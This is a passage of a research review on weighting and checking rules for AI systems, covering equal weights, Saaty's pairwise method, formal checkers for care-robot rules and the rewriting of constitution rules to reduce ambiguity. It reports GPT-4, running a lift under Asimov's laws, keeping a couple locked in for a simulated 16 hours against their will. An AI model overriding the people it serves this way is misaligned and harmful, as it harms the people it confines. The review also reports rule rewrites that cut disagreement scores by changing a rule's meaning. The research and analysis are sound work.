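| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades, judges from Illinois | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, judges from Oregon | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights beat the judges every time and beat regression in three of the four rows. One reason is that regression needs roughly 15 or 20 cases for each predictor to find stable weights. Another is that moderate changes in weights barely change the result. For example, if $X$ and $Y$ are uncorrelated, $X + 2Y$ and $2X + Y$ still have a correlation of 0.80.

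Dawes sets several conditions for this. The variables must be on a common scale, since adding raw test scores to grade averages would be meaningless. People must know whether higher or lower values of each variable go with more of the outcome, and that pattern must hold reliably. The variables should not be negatively correlated with each other. Someone must also have chosen good variables, which Dawes considers the real contribution of experts.

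He also describes a dispute in Denver over which bullet the police should use. Policymakers wanted to stop attackers, avoid serious injury and protect bystanders, but couldn't agree on how much weight to give each criterion. The researchers Hammond and Adelman suggested equal weights. Ballistics experts rated the bullets on each criterion, and the city adopted the winner, which stopped attackers better than the old bullet and was less likely to injure. However, the ratings for injury and for danger to bystanders were almost perfectly correlated, so equal weights gave about two thirds of the total to what was nearly one measurement. This double counting may have done little harm, since only eight bullets were not plainly worse than some other bullet, and any set of weights would have chosen one of those eight.

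Equal weights are therefore a sensible starting point when nobody can defend better ones. But ethical rules often fail to meet Dawes's conditions when the weights matter. In the bathroom example, any plan that brings help fast invades privacy, so fast help and privacy are negatively correlated across the available plans. With equal weights, waiting wins by 2 to 1, and the plans tie after the reviewer merges the duplicate rules. Dawes also measured success over many cases, where errors partly cancel out, whereas a care robot that ranks most plans well can still get the one emergency wrong.

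### Comparing rules two at a time

Thomas Saaty developed the Analytic Hierarchy Process, the best-known method of pairwise comparison, in the early 1970s. R. W. Saaty's *The Analytic Hierarchy Process* (1987) describes how a person compares two criteria at a time on a scale from 1 to 9, where 1 means that they are equally important, 3 that one is moderately more important, 5 strongly, 7 very strongly and 9 extremely. The answers go into a matrix in which the entry $a_{ij}$ is how many times as important criterion $i$ is as criterion $j$, and the reverse entry $a_{ji}$ is $1/a_{ij}$.

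Take three rules in order of importance: fast help, privacy and finishing chores. Suppose the reviewer gives every "more important" the same ratio, 2. The matrix is

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 & 2 \\ 1/2 & 1 & 2 \\ 1/2 & 1/2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

These answers don't quite fit together. If fast help counts twice as much as privacy, and privacy twice as much as chores, fast help should count four times as much as chores, but the matrix has 2. No set of weights can reproduce all three answers, so the method looks for a compromise. It finds the weights $w$ that satisfy

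$$A w = \lambda_{\max} w$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest number for which this works. Mathematicians call $w$ the principal eigenvector of the matrix. Each row of the equation collects several estimates of one criterion's weight. For example, twice the weight of privacy is one estimate of the weight of fast help, and twice the weight of chores is another. If the answers are consistent, all the estimates agree and $\lambda_{\max}$ equals the number of criteria, $n$. If they are not, $\lambda_{\max}$ is larger.

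*On the Measurement of Intangibles* (Thomas Saaty, 2013) gives an exact formula for three criteria. Here it yields $\lambda_{\max} = 1 + 2^{1/3} + 2^{-1/3} \approx 3.054$ and weights of about 0.49, 0.31 and 0.20. If the reviewer had answered 4 for fast help against chores, the weights would have been 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14. Using one fixed ratio therefore keeps the order of the weights but brings them closer together.

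The consistency index measures how far the answers are from fitting together:

$$CI = \frac{\lambda_{\max} - n}{n - 1}$$

The consistency index here is about 0.027. Dividing it by 0.58, the average index for randomly filled matrices with three criteria in R. W. Saaty's table, gives a consistency ratio of about 0.046. Thomas Saaty recommends a ratio below 0.05 for three criteria, below 0.09 for four, and no more than about 0.10 for longer lists, so this matrix just passes.

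A reviewer's answers really contradict each other if they say that fast help matters twice as much as privacy, privacy twice as much as chores, and chores twice as much as fast help. The weights then come out equal and the ratio is about 0.43, so the software should send the reviewer back to the questions.

Saaty's procedure is to find the answer that fits worst with the rest and ask the person to reconsider it. In an invented example about a family buying a house, the family first says the neighbourhood is six times as important as the condition of the building. Their other answers imply it is only about half as important, and changing the answer to one half helps bring the consistency ratio down to an acceptable level. Reconsidering may well expose a slip, but it may also persuade someone to reverse a view they really held because the software flagged it, and the flagged answer may be the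 one they had thought about most. If the family won't change any answer, Saaty advises postponing the decision until they understand the criteria better.

A low consistency ratio doesn't show that the weights are right, or even that the list of rules is sound. In the bathroom example, fast help counts 5/3 times as much as either privacy or obedience, which have equal weight. These comparisons are perfectly consistent, so the ratio is zero, but the rule set may still count one concern twice.

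The scale itself distorts the weights somewhat. With only two criteria, changing an answer from 1 to 2 raises the larger weight from 0.50 to 0.67, while changing it from 8 to 9 raises it only from 0.89 to 0.90. Labeling the answers with words doesn't solve this problem. Pöyhönen compared the usual scale, on which "strongly more important" means 5, with one on which it means 2.33. People chose the phrase about equally often (22% and 18% of the time), although it affected the weights very differently.

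When reviewers disagree, Saaty's method takes the geometric mean of their answers. If one says privacy is four times as important as speed and another says it is a quarter as important, the mean is 1, so the system treats the two as equal even though neither reviewer thinks they are.

The method can also compare the options themselves in pairs, but then adding an option can reverse the ranking of the others. In an example from R. W. Saaty, tax-free bonds beat securities by 0.54 to 0.46. When savings accounts are added, securities come first with 0.36 and bonds come last with 0.30, although nobody changed a weight or a view about bonds and securities. A planner that scored plans only against each other could similarly switch from one plan to another because it had found a third, even if it didn't choose the third. Scoring each plan against a fixed standard avoids this.

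### When a language model sets the weights

In *Not All Criteria Matter*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) gave Saaty's questions to a language model to get better weights for rubrics, the lists of criteria that researchers use to score a model's answers. In one of their examples, an answer that explains both the benefits and the drawbacks of longer opening hours loses to a less thorough answer because the latter's recommendation satisfies three overlapping criteria. This is the same as the bathroom problem, but here researchers can measure how often it leads to the wrong choice.

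Their method gives the model a user's question, the full rubric and two of the criteria, and has it choose which criterion should count for more. The method repeats the comparison with the two criteria in reverse order and treats them as equal if the answers differ. Every accepted preference gets the same fixed ratio, as in the matrix above, and the weights come from the principal eigenvector. If the consistency ratio is too high, the model repeats all the comparisons, this time shown its earlier answers and reasons, and the method keeps the new answers only if they are more consistent.

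Yang and colleagues tested this on six benchmarks in which each item has two answers and a label saying which is better. A method chooses correctly if it gives the better answer the higher score. All methods used the same criteria and the same verdicts on whether an answer met them, so only the weights differed. The table shows the percentage of correct choices for equal weights, weights a model assigned directly, a method that only reduces the weight of overlapping criteria, and pairwise comparison.

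| Benchmark | Equal | Direct | Less overlap | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | 77.1 | 77.8 | 78.0 | 79.5 |
| ResearchQA | 58.3 | 58.9 | 61.0 | 61.2 |
| JudgeBench | 76.2 | 77.0 | 77.2 | 78.3 |
| RM-Bench, chat | 74.0 | 73.1 | 76.0 | 76.9 |
| RewardBench, hard chat | 80.5 | 80.2 | 81.5 | 81.8 |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 72.0 | 72.3 | 74.4 | 76.2 |

Pairwise weights did best on all six benchmarks. Their largest gain over equal weights was 5.79% in relative terms, or 4.2 percentage points, and the average gain was 2.6 points. Yang and colleagues chose the fixed ratio and the consistency threshold separately for each benchmark, which may slightly inflate the results. But on the four benchmarks where they varied the ratio, every value they tried from 2 upwards still beat the best competing method on average.

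Asking the model directly for numbers gained only 0.2 points on average and did worse than equal weights on two benchmarks. Asking for coarse levels of importance gained about 1.5 points, which is mildly encouraging for short scales like the one in Principles2Plan. Reducing overlap gained 1.7 points without considering importance. A good part of the benefit may therefore come from not counting the same thing twice, especially since the model is also instructed to rank duplicates lower in the pairwise method.

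The form of the question also affected accuracy. When the model compared all the pairs in a single request, accuracy on JudgeBench fell from 78.3% to 75.8%, slightly below the accuracy with equal weights.

Yang and colleagues then used the scores as rewards to train three small language models. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a model's answers beat reference answers, the smallest model's length-corrected win rate rose from 16.7% before training to 19.1% after training with equal weights and to 23.5% with pairwise weights. The other two models also did better with pairwise weights, by smaller margins. The weights did change behaviour here, but the evaluation wasn't fully independent because GPT-4.1 both set the weights and judged the final answers.

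These results conflict with Dawes less than they appear to. Equal weights chose correctly about 73% of the time, compared with about 76% for the best method, and carelessly chosen weights did hardly better than equal ones, both of which Dawes would have expected. The remaining gap appears where his conditions don't hold. People had picked his variables as good predictors, whereas the rubrics include trivial and overlapping criteria. Several of the benchmarks also pair a correct answer with a worse one that looks better, so criteria about style and substance favour different answers. A machine-drafted rule set probably resembles these rubrics more than it resembles a student's test scores, which is a reason to merge duplicate rules before setting exact weights.

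No person set any of the weights in these experiments, so the experiments don't show whether a reviewer would set them better or worse than the model. Yang and colleagues doubt that a model knows enough to judge importance in specialised fields such as healthcare, and suggest that experts supply some of the comparisons. That would be a lot of work for a long rule set, since ten rules make 45 pairs and twenty make 190. Saaty advises comparing no more than about seven things at a time. An expert could instead compare groups of rules, or only the pairs where the model's answer depended on which rule came first.

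## Checking a rule set for conflicts, gaps and ambiguity

A reviewer who reads a rule set from top to bottom is unlikely to compare every rule with every other. Some conflicts also involve three rules, or arise only in circumstances that nobody anticipated. A system that adds up weighted rules resolves such a conflict in favor of the side with more weight, but a robot that must obey every rule has no option that complies with them all. Software can search for these problems if someone first writes the rules in a formal language.

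Most of the research on software for checking rule sets comes from groups at the universities of Toronto and York. It covers how draft rules are corrected, and in nearly all of it people rather than machines wrote the rules. None of these studies tested whether a robot behaved better with the corrected rules.

### The SLEEC language

SLEEC stands for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural. It is the restricted language that Calinescu and colleagues use for their home-care robot, and it reads enough like English for lawyers, ethicists and doctors to work with it. The author of a rule set first lists the events that the system can detect or cause, such as a fall or a phone call, and the measures that it can check at any moment, such as whether the user is undressed. Four words then combine these into rules. "When" introduces the event that triggers the rule, "then" the response, "within"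 a time limit, and "unless" an exception. For example:

> when OpenCurtainRequest then OpenCurtain within 30 minutes unless underDressed

A response can also be a ban, such as "not OpenCurtain within 40 minutes". A fifth word, "otherwise", introduces a fallback for when the robot misses a time limit.

"Unless" causes trouble when exceptions pile up. In the rule that Townsend and colleagues wrote for the dressing robot, the robot leaves the curtains closed if the user is undressed, but opens them after all if the user is highly distressed. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) traces a logical flaw in earlier formal versions of this rule, which treated "unless" as "or". Let $p$ stand for "the robot opens the curtains", $q$ for "the user is undressed" and $r$ for "the user is highly distressed". There are then two ways to combine the exceptions, and they are not equivalent:

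$$p \lor q \lor r \qquad \text{and} \qquad (p \lor q) \land (p \lor r)$$

The first version lets the robot keep the curtains closed if the user is undressed or distressed. The second lets it do so only if the user is both, which is when the rule was meant to have the curtains open. Treating the exceptions as a chain, in which each one overrides the one before it, fixes this. A reviewer who sees only the English sentence can't tell which of these versions the software uses.

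### Five faults

In *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024) define a rule set by the behaviours it permits. A behaviour is a timed record of events and measures, such as a fall at minute 0 and a call at minute 1. Their checker looks for five faults.

| Fault | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuous conflict | Whenever something triggers the rule, the robot has to break some rule | The robot must open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request, but must not open them for 40 minutes after one |
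| Situational conflict | This happens in some situations but not all | The robot must call emergency services after a smoke alarm, but must not call them if a person on the floor doesn't assent |
| Redundancy | Removing the rule permits nothing new | The robot must open the curtains within 30 minutes, but other rules already make it do so within 20 |
| Insufficiency | The robot can obey every rule and still do something the reviewer has listed as harmful | The robot must call for help after a fall, but no rule stops it from then wandering off |
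| Over-restrictiveness | The robot can't do something the reviewer has listed as necessary without breaking a rule | The robot should stay with a fallen user for 30 minutes, but must call support within 10 and leave within 15 of the call |

Let $L(R)$ be the set of behaviours that the rule set $R$ permits. A rule $r$ is redundant when $L(R \setminus r) \subseteq L(R)$. The rule set is insufficient against a harm $c$ when $L(R) \cap L(c) \neq \emptyset$, and over-restrictive for a purpose $p$ when $L(R) \cap L(p) = \emptyset$. The first three faults in the table depend only on the rules, while the last two also depend on $c$ and $p$, which a person has to supply.

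The checker translates the rules into logic and uses a solver to check whether any behaviour meets a given list of conditions. To test a rule for redundancy, it looks for a behaviour that obeys all the other rules but breaks this one. If the solver finds one, the reviewer can inspect it as an example. If none exists, the rule is redundant, and the checker uses the solver's proof to highlight the clauses responsible.

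Situational conflicts are harder to find because the checker has to show that every way a situation could continue breaks a rule. It searches only for cases in which other rules block a required response, so it can miss other situational conflicts, and a clean result doesn't prove that the rule set has none.

### A fallen user and an emergency call

Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu (2025), in *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs*, give an example with two rules for a care robot. With the names shortened, they are:

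- Rule 1: when UserFallen then CallSupport within 2 minutes, unless emergencyLevel > 4 then CallSupport
- Rule 2: when UserFallen and emergencyLevel < 2 then not CallSupport within 2 minutes

Each rule makes sense on its own. The first gets help to someone who has fallen, immediately if the emergency is severe. The second avoids calling an ambulance for a stumble.

Suppose the robot detects a fall and rates the emergency at level 1. Rule 1 requires it to call within two minutes, because the rule's exception doesn't apply, but Rule 2 forbids it from doing so. The robot will break one of the rules whatever it does. At level 3 only Rule 1 applies, so there is no conflict.

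The conflict is situational for Rule 1, because the robot can obey that rule after a more serious fall. It is vacuous for Rule 2, because every fall that triggers Rule 2 also triggers Rule 1, so the robot can never obey Rule 2 without breaking Rule 1.

The conflict can also hide other faults. No behaviour that includes a minor fall obeys both rules, so if the reviewer asks whether the rules could ever let the robot abandon someone after a minor fall, the checker will report that they couldn't, which is technically correct but useless.

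A reviewer could fix the conflict by adding an exception for minor falls to Rule 1, or by deleting Rule 2. The choice depends on how often a fall that looks minor turns out to be serious and how much an unnecessary call upsets the user. The checker has no information about either. It would also accept a worse repair, such as shortening the ban in Rule 2 to one minute. The robot could then obey both rules by waiting a minute before calling, but it would call about every minor fall, and do so late.

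### Faults in rules that experts had already reviewed

Feng and colleagues tested their checker, LEGOS-SLEEC, on nine systems, including the dressing robot, a drone that looks for diseased trees, a hospital triage robot and a program that monitors drivers' attention. Eight people, among them an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher and a psychologist, wrote 233 rules in small teams. The teams reviewed and agreed on the rules by hand before anyone ran the checker, which took less than a minute per system.

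The rules still contained many faults, although the published totals differ. The detailed results of Feng and colleagues add up to 68 faults: 38 insufficiencies, 20 situational conflicts, 8 redundancies and 2 cases of over-restrictiveness. Their summary gives 62. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025), which describes a later version of the tool, gives 40 for what appear to be the same 233 rules. On any of these counts, one fault remained for every three to six rules after careful reading.

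Feng and colleagues found no vacuous conflicts, which they attribute to the manual review. The situational conflicts that remained were much harder to see. Each depended on two or three particular measures out of the 20 to 33 that a system could check, so a reader would have had to imagine that exact combination.

More than half of the faults were gaps, and for these the checker relied heavily on people. Someone had to describe a harm before the checker could test whether the rules prevented it, so it can't report a gap that leads to a harm nobody has thought of. The experts then had to decide whether each reported gap was real. They debated, for example, whether it is bad for patients to be able to disconnect the sensors that track their health. They dismissed six reports as spurious.

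When the experts repaired the faults, 60% of their changes added a rule, 23% refined one, 10% deleted one and 7% merged rules. Checking therefore tends to make a rule set longer. Each new rule can cause new conflicts, and a planner that adds up weights may count the same concern twice.

The experts found the checker's explanations helpful and estimated that using it from the start would have saved them at least ten hours of manual review. But they also co-authored the study, so they weren't neutral judges of the tool. It helps that Feng and colleagues kept the people who built it separate from the people who wrote the rules. The study also had no comparison group that looked for the same faults without the checker.

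Kolyakov and colleagues later simplified the explanations because the experts had complained that they were cluttered. For one conflict, the old version listed 21 measures, only one of which mattered, and the new version listed three. A philosopher, a software engineer, a psychologist and a doctor each tried both versions. With the new version, their average time to resolve a conflict fell by about 40%, and their average time to close a gap fell by about half. The size of the improvement is uncertain because only four people took part, the two versions were tested on different cases, and only the new version had auto-complete. A list of related rules helped them close a gap when the list was short, but a list of nine rules was no more useful than reading the whole set.

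### Conflicts that depend on what words mean

A solver treats the names of events as arbitrary labels. Suppose that when the battery is low, one rule mutes notifications and another sends the user a warning. A person can see that the rules conflict, but the solver treats the two responses as unrelated and reports no conflict.

*Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (Feng, Marsso and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to supply the missing common sense. In its method, RAINCOAT, the model proposes relations between a system's capabilities, for example that two events can't happen together or that one must come before another. A program removes proposals that contradict each other, experts accept or reject the rest, and the checker runs again with the accepted relations.

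Using this method, a version of GPT-4 proposed 103 relations across the nine systems from the LEGOS-SLEEC study, and the experts accepted 53. The model did worst on the program that monitors drivers' attention, where the experts rejected 8 of 9 proposals. That was in 2024, and a current model would very likely make fewer bad suggestions.

The 53 accepted relations exposed 13 new faults, six of them vacuous conflicts and seven redundancies. Nine of the 13 were in the rules for the hospital triage robot. The same rules had already passed a manual review and a check that found no vacuous conflicts. That check's result was correct when the terms in the rules were treated as labels without meaning, but the accepted relations between the terms showed that six of the rules were impossible to follow.

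In a second experiment, two pairs of experts wrote rules for two new systems, a phone app for people with chronic lung disease and a robot for people with dementia. The experts worked without guidance, with a procedure that applied ethical principles to every capability of the system, or with both the procedure and the checker.

| Method | System | Experts | Rules | Vacuous conflicts | Situational conflicts | Redundancies |
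|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | Lung app | Philosopher, psychologist | 19 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Procedure only | Dementia robot | Lawyer, doctor | 57 | 22 | 2 | 12 |
| Procedure and checker | Lung app | Lawyer, doctor | 28 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Procedure and checker | Dementia robot | Philosopher, psychologist | 26 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An unaided rule set can go badly wrong when its writers try to be thorough, as happened with the set of 57 rules. It had 22 vacuous conflicts, which is a lot even though one contradiction can count more than once, since it may make several rules impossible to follow. Feng and colleagues judged that the number of rules had made manual checking infeasible. With the checker, both pairs removed every fault within three rounds of repair, but this took at least twice as long as using the procedure alone.

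The first row shows why these counts should be read with caution. The unguided rules had no conflicts or redundancies, mainly because there were few of them and they dealt with separate matters. This rule set ties for the fewest faults, but it covered less of what the app could do, and Feng and colleagues considered it the least comprehensive.

The comparison has other weaknesses. There were only four experts, who were again co-authors, and each pair used the checker on one system and worked without it on another. One pair ended up with 57 rules for the dementia robot and the other with 26, and nobody tested which set would lead to better care for a person with dementia.

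### Repairs with a language model's help

A conflict report doesn't help much if the reviewer can't understand it. The checker that Kleijwegt and colleagues use describes the conflict over the fallen user only as a sequence: the fall, the emergency level, and a series of clock ticks. Their tool, SLEEC-LLM, gives a language model this sequence, the rules and a description of the robot. The model then explains the conflict in ordinary language and suggests two ways to fix it.

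Kleijwegt and colleagues tried the tool in 2025 with two small groups of experts in law, ethics and psychology. Each group had 25 minutes to repair a rule set that contained four deliberate conflicts.

| System | Model's help | Time used | Conflicts fixed | Rounds of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care robot | Yes | 12.5 minutes | 4 of 4 | 4 |
| Forest drone | Yes | 25 minutes | 4 of 4 | 6 |
| Care robot | No | 25 minutes (ran out) | 2 of 4 | 6 |
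| Forest drone | No | 25 minutes (ran out) | 2 of 4 | 8 |

Kleijwegt and colleagues report that the model reduced both the average time to fix an error and the number of rounds by 63%. These figures make sense only if they are measured per conflict fixed. The groups fixed eight conflicts in 37.5 minutes with the model (about 4.7 minutes each) and four in 50 minutes without it (12.5 minutes each), a reduction of 62.5% in the time per conflict. Total time fell by only a quarter, although the time limit stopped the unaided groups before they had finished.

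Both groups used the model first and then worked without it on the other system, and two groups are too few to tell how this order affected the results. Practice should have made the second task easier, so the order may have hidden part of the model's benefit. But the experts may have been tired by the second task, or learned less about the checker because the model had been interpreting it for them.

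The study counted a conflict as fixed once the checker stopped reporting it, so making the robot wait a minute before calling for help would have counted as a fix. The experts felt more confident with the model's help, but the study didn't measure whether they weighed its suggestions or simply accepted them. It would have been useful for other experts, without knowing which repairs involved the model, to judge whether the repaired rules still did what their authors wanted.

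### When readers disagree about a rule

A formal rule has one meaning, even if it is the wrong one, but many AI systems receive their rules as ordinary text, which a language model then interprets. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a conversation in which GPT-4 was told to run a lift under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm. A couple wanted to go to the lobby during a lockdown for a deadly virus. GPT-4 shut the doors and kept them shut for a simulated 16 hours while the couple shouted and cried. It treated imprisonment as the lesser harm, an interpretation that the wording of the law does not rule out.

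He and colleagues measure this kind of ambiguity by how much different readers disagree. They took 56 rules from the constitution that Anthropic published for its model Claude, a constitution being a written set of principles used to train or guide a language model. Five open models then judged whether the answers in real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. If $P(y)$ is the share of readers who give the verdict $y$ (yes or no), the disagreement over an answer is its entropy:

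$$D = -\sum_{y} P(y) \log_2 P(y)$$

The entropy of the five models' judgements is 0 if they all agree, about 0.72 if one dissents and about 0.97 if they split three to two. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model dissented on more than half of the answers. The models disagreed most often, 94% of the time, about a rule that an answer must clearly recognise a right to equality and fair treatment. If someone asks for a recipe, for example, it is unclear whether an answer that never mentions equality breaks the rule.

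The models also disagreed less when they all received the same instruction on how to interpret a rule. He and colleagues adapted 12 such instructions from principles that American judges use, such as following a rule's exact words or its purpose. Telling the models to treat any list in a rule as complete cut their average disagreement over the equality rule from 0.81 to 0.55. No single instruction reduced disagreement for every rule, and some increased it slightly.

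Disagreement between models isn't always due to the wording, though. He and colleagues also told a single model to read each rule in all 12 ways. The equality rule, which had divided the five models the most, now produced the least disagreement of the 56 rules, at no more than 0.03. A reviewer who rewrites a rule to suit one model may therefore find that another model interprets it differently.

Even so, disagreement is a useful sign of where to look. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) describes a much larger test of model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how their models should behave. Twelve leading models responded to more than 300,000 scenarios that each forced a choice between two values. Where the models disagreed strongly, they violated the specification 5 to 13 times as often. Many of these scenarios exposed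 principles that contradicted each other or were too vague to separate a good answer from a bad one. A reviewer with a long rule set could start with the rules on which models disagree most.

### Rewrites that change the meaning

He and colleagues also tried to remove the ambiguity automatically. They picked the five rules on which the 12 ways of reading differed most and had a small language model rewrite them. In one method, the model received three conversations that had caused disagreement and wrote ten new versions of the rule. The method kept the version that produced the least disagreement and repeated the process until the improvement became negligible. In the other, they trained the model with a reward for reducing disagreement and a smaller reward for staying close to the original text.

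Both methods could make readers agree. On 5,000 new conversations, the best rewrites cut disagreement from 0.27–0.41 to less than 0.1. Seven people then compared the rewrites with the originals to see whether the meaning had changed.

The first method's rewrites often changed a rule's meaning. One original rule required an answer to minimise long-term risks for humanity. The rewrite required "at least one original, sustainable, and safety-promoting song or rhyme" that teaches good behaviour. Six of the seven people thought this significantly changed the meaning, and the seventh was unsure. He et al. explain that the first method sometimes tailored a rule too closely to the conversations it had seen.

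The rewrite does meet the method's goal, however, because readers can agree more easily on whether an answer contains a song than on whether it reduces long-term risk. The score measures disagreement rather than compliance, so it is zero even if all readers agree that every answer breaks the rule.

A subtler rewrite is more worrying than the song, which nobody would approve. One original rule required an answer to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty. In the version that He and colleagues selected as the best, an answer must not promote or condone them. Disagreement fell from 0.27 to 0.03, and most of the seven people saw no substantial change in meaning. But the new rule no longer requires the system to speak against these practices. If a user describes plans to humiliate a prisoner and asks for help with the spelling, an answer that only corrects the spelling arguably satisfies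 the new rule but not the original. The selected rewrites of the rules on privacy and freedom of thought also replaced a duty to respect a right with a ban on violating it.

The reward for staying close to the original text helped, and people objected to fewer of the rewrites from the second method. But that reward is based on how many characters change, and changing only a few can reverse a rule. He and colleagues accept that consistency doesn't guarantee that a rule matches its author's intent, and recommend that people review the final wording. Their results suggest that reviewers should also see examples, including some where the old and new wording might lead to different verdicts, because most people who compared the two sentences didn't notice that a duty had been lost.

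### Consistent rules that are still bad

Conflict checks compare rules with each other and ambiguity checks compare how readers understand them, so both can miss a rule that fails to meet people's needs. For example, a rule set whose only rule forbids the robot to call anyone for an hour after a fall has no conflicts or redundancies, and every reader would understand it in the same way. Only a test for insufficiency could expose the problem, and only if someone had listed an unanswered fall as a harm.

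In *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems*, Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues (2026) try to keep that comparison possible by recording why each rule exists. They object that checking only the rules leaves people's intentions implicit. In their method, people first describe goals, such as respect for a patient's consent, and link each goal to a value, such as autonomy. Software then uses fixed templates to generate SLEEC rules from the goals, and LEGOS-SLEEC checks the rules.

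They tried this on a network of body sensors that monitors a patient's health. The checker found a conflict that arises when a patient switches from full to partial monitoring while the system is tracking them outdoors. One rule then requires the system to stop tracking, and another requires it to continue. Each rule is linked to a goal, so the people in charge can see that they are choosing between respecting the patient's consent and detecting an emergency, and can record the reason for their choice. Silva Junior and colleagues allow such trade-offs only for values that are negotiable, and treat requirements such as safety certification as fixed.

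The case study shows only that the method is feasible, since it didn't test whether people make better choices when they can see the goals. The recorded goals would at least have helped with the fallen user. With a note that Rule 2 exists to spare people needless calls, a reviewer could easily see that a repair that makes the same call a minute later is wrong, even though it passes the checker.

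## What experts do when given a rule editor

In the conflict-checking studies, software flagged which rules the experts should look at, but a reviewer with an ordinary editor has to decide that alone. Researchers have watched people do this, although the rules were mostly for how a language model scores or summarises text, and none controlled a robot. These studies show how people edit machine-generated criteria and rules. Some also measure how edits change a system's output, but the researchers usually made those edits themselves.

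### How Attune derives its rules

*Who's Keeping Score?* (Chopra, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to rule review. It describes Attune, which helps people use a language model to score large numbers of texts, such as student essays or notes on injured patients. In one simulated disaster, GPT-4.1 gave two children the highest severity score, 4 out of 4. One had no pulse and wasn't breathing. The other was bleeding from the ears but had a pulse and made eye contact, and clinicians had given that child a 2. Someone who sees only the scores can't tell what the model got wrong.

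Attune first has the model compare records two at a time. The model decides which should score higher, or that they tie, and lists its reasons. It then merges the reasons from all the comparisons into a list of criteria, such as whether a patient is unresponsive, and checks every record against every criterion.

The scores come from the comparisons. If the model ranks A above B, B above C and C above A, no scores can satisfy all three verdicts, so Attune looks for the scores that contradict the verdicts least. It minimises

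$$\sum_j w_j v_j$$

where $v_j$ is 1 if the scores contradict comparison $j$ and 0 if they don't, and $w_j$ is 2 for a tie and 1 for any other verdict.

Attune writes rules only after it has scored the records. For each score, it looks for conditions that are much more common among records with that score than among the rest, and joins them with "and". The rules therefore describe existing scores, whereas Principles2Plan uses its rules to produce the plan. Chopra and colleagues treat Attune's rules as useful patterns and as a way to change the scores, and don't claim that the rules explain the model's judgements.

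Users can edit almost everything they see, and Attune converts each edit into a constraint on the scores or a change to the data behind them.

| What the user does | What Attune does |
|---|---|
| Drags a record to another score | Fixes the record at that score |
| Sets a range for a record | Keeps its score within the range |
| Edits a rule | Gives every record that matches the rule the score the user chose |
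| Chooses how many records should get each score | Moves towards those numbers unless other edits prevent it |
| Removes a criterion | Discards the comparisons whose reasons mentioned it |
| Adds a criterion | Checks every record against it |

The first three edits are hard constraints, so they override the model's comparisons. Users can also type a request, which an assistant turns into a plan of these edits for the user to approve or reject.

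As the algorithm is written, the scores depend only on the comparisons and the user's constraints, so adding a criterion changes no score until someone uses that criterion in a further edit. A surgeon who adds "age" to the list could easily believe, wrongly, that the system already takes age into account.

### What eight experts changed

Chopra and colleagues watched eight people use Attune for 35 to 40 minutes each. The participants were an emergency surgeon, a healthcare compliance specialist, a property lawyer, three teaching assistants and two people who evaluate AI systems. Each worked on one scoring task, such as ranking patients by severity or flagging risky leases.

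The experts started by reading a few records and comparing their own scores with Attune's, then turned to the criteria. Five added one or two criteria, and five deleted between one and three. The surgeon added age because losing blood is more dangerous for a child. The lawyer deleted a criterion about indemnity clauses that applied to only one lease. A teaching assistant deleted "addresses both sides" because it double-counted what the separate criteria for addressing positive and negative effects already covered.

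After this first inspection, they rarely went back to the criteria. They spent most of the remaining time changing scores by dragging records, typing requests or choosing a different distribution. The criteria still helped them find problems. One teaching assistant clicked on two criteria, saw that essays about the harms of computers scored 7 while essays about the benefits scored 8, and suspected that the model was biased towards the optimistic ones.

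The experts wanted rules to combine in different ways. The surgeon wanted a criterion's importance to depend on the case, since altered consciousness matters more after an alcohol overdose than after an injury, and high blood pressure matters more in a pregnant patient. One teaching assistant found rules joined by "and" unnatural for grading essays and wanted a weighted sum, with two points added for reflecting on personal experience and one subtracted for each grammatical error.

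Attune supports neither approach well, because its criteria have no importance weights. Another teaching assistant wanted the number of examples to matter less and persuasive reasoning to matter more, but had to express this through the edits in the table. The 1-to-5 levels in Principles2Plan would come closer to what the first teaching assistant wanted, but they wouldn't help the surgeon, who needs the same criterion to count differently for different patients.

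### Whether the experts trusted the criteria too quickly

Six of the eight experts quickly agreed that Attune's criteria were complete and necessary for their task. Some added a criterion of their own and, when they saw that no record met it, concluded that Attune hadn't missed anything.

That is a weak test, because it shows at most that this one criterion makes no difference to these records. Other criteria could still be missing. The result could also mean that the model misinterpreted the new criterion or failed to detect it in the text. Chopra and colleagues acknowledge that Attune can only find criteria that appear in the records it is given, so a list derived only from adult patients might contain nothing about age.

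A separate test provides better evidence for the criteria. Chopra and colleagues ran the process with four different language models, and 91% of the criteria came from at least two of them. The overlap between the models' lists was 0.84 for triage and 0.53 for essays (1 means identical lists). The criteria therefore don't just reflect one model's quirks, although several models can miss the same things. The models' scores agreed less, especially for essays, where agreement was 0.42 on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect).

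Chopra and colleagues leave measuring over-reliance to future work. They suggest that inspecting the criteria slows people down in a useful way, and the experts did read individual records and dispute some scores. On average, the experts rated both the quality of the scores and their sense of control at 4 out of 5, but people who trusted a bad list would probably give similar ratings. A more direct test would be to plant a few plausible but wrong criteria in the list and count how many the experts delete.

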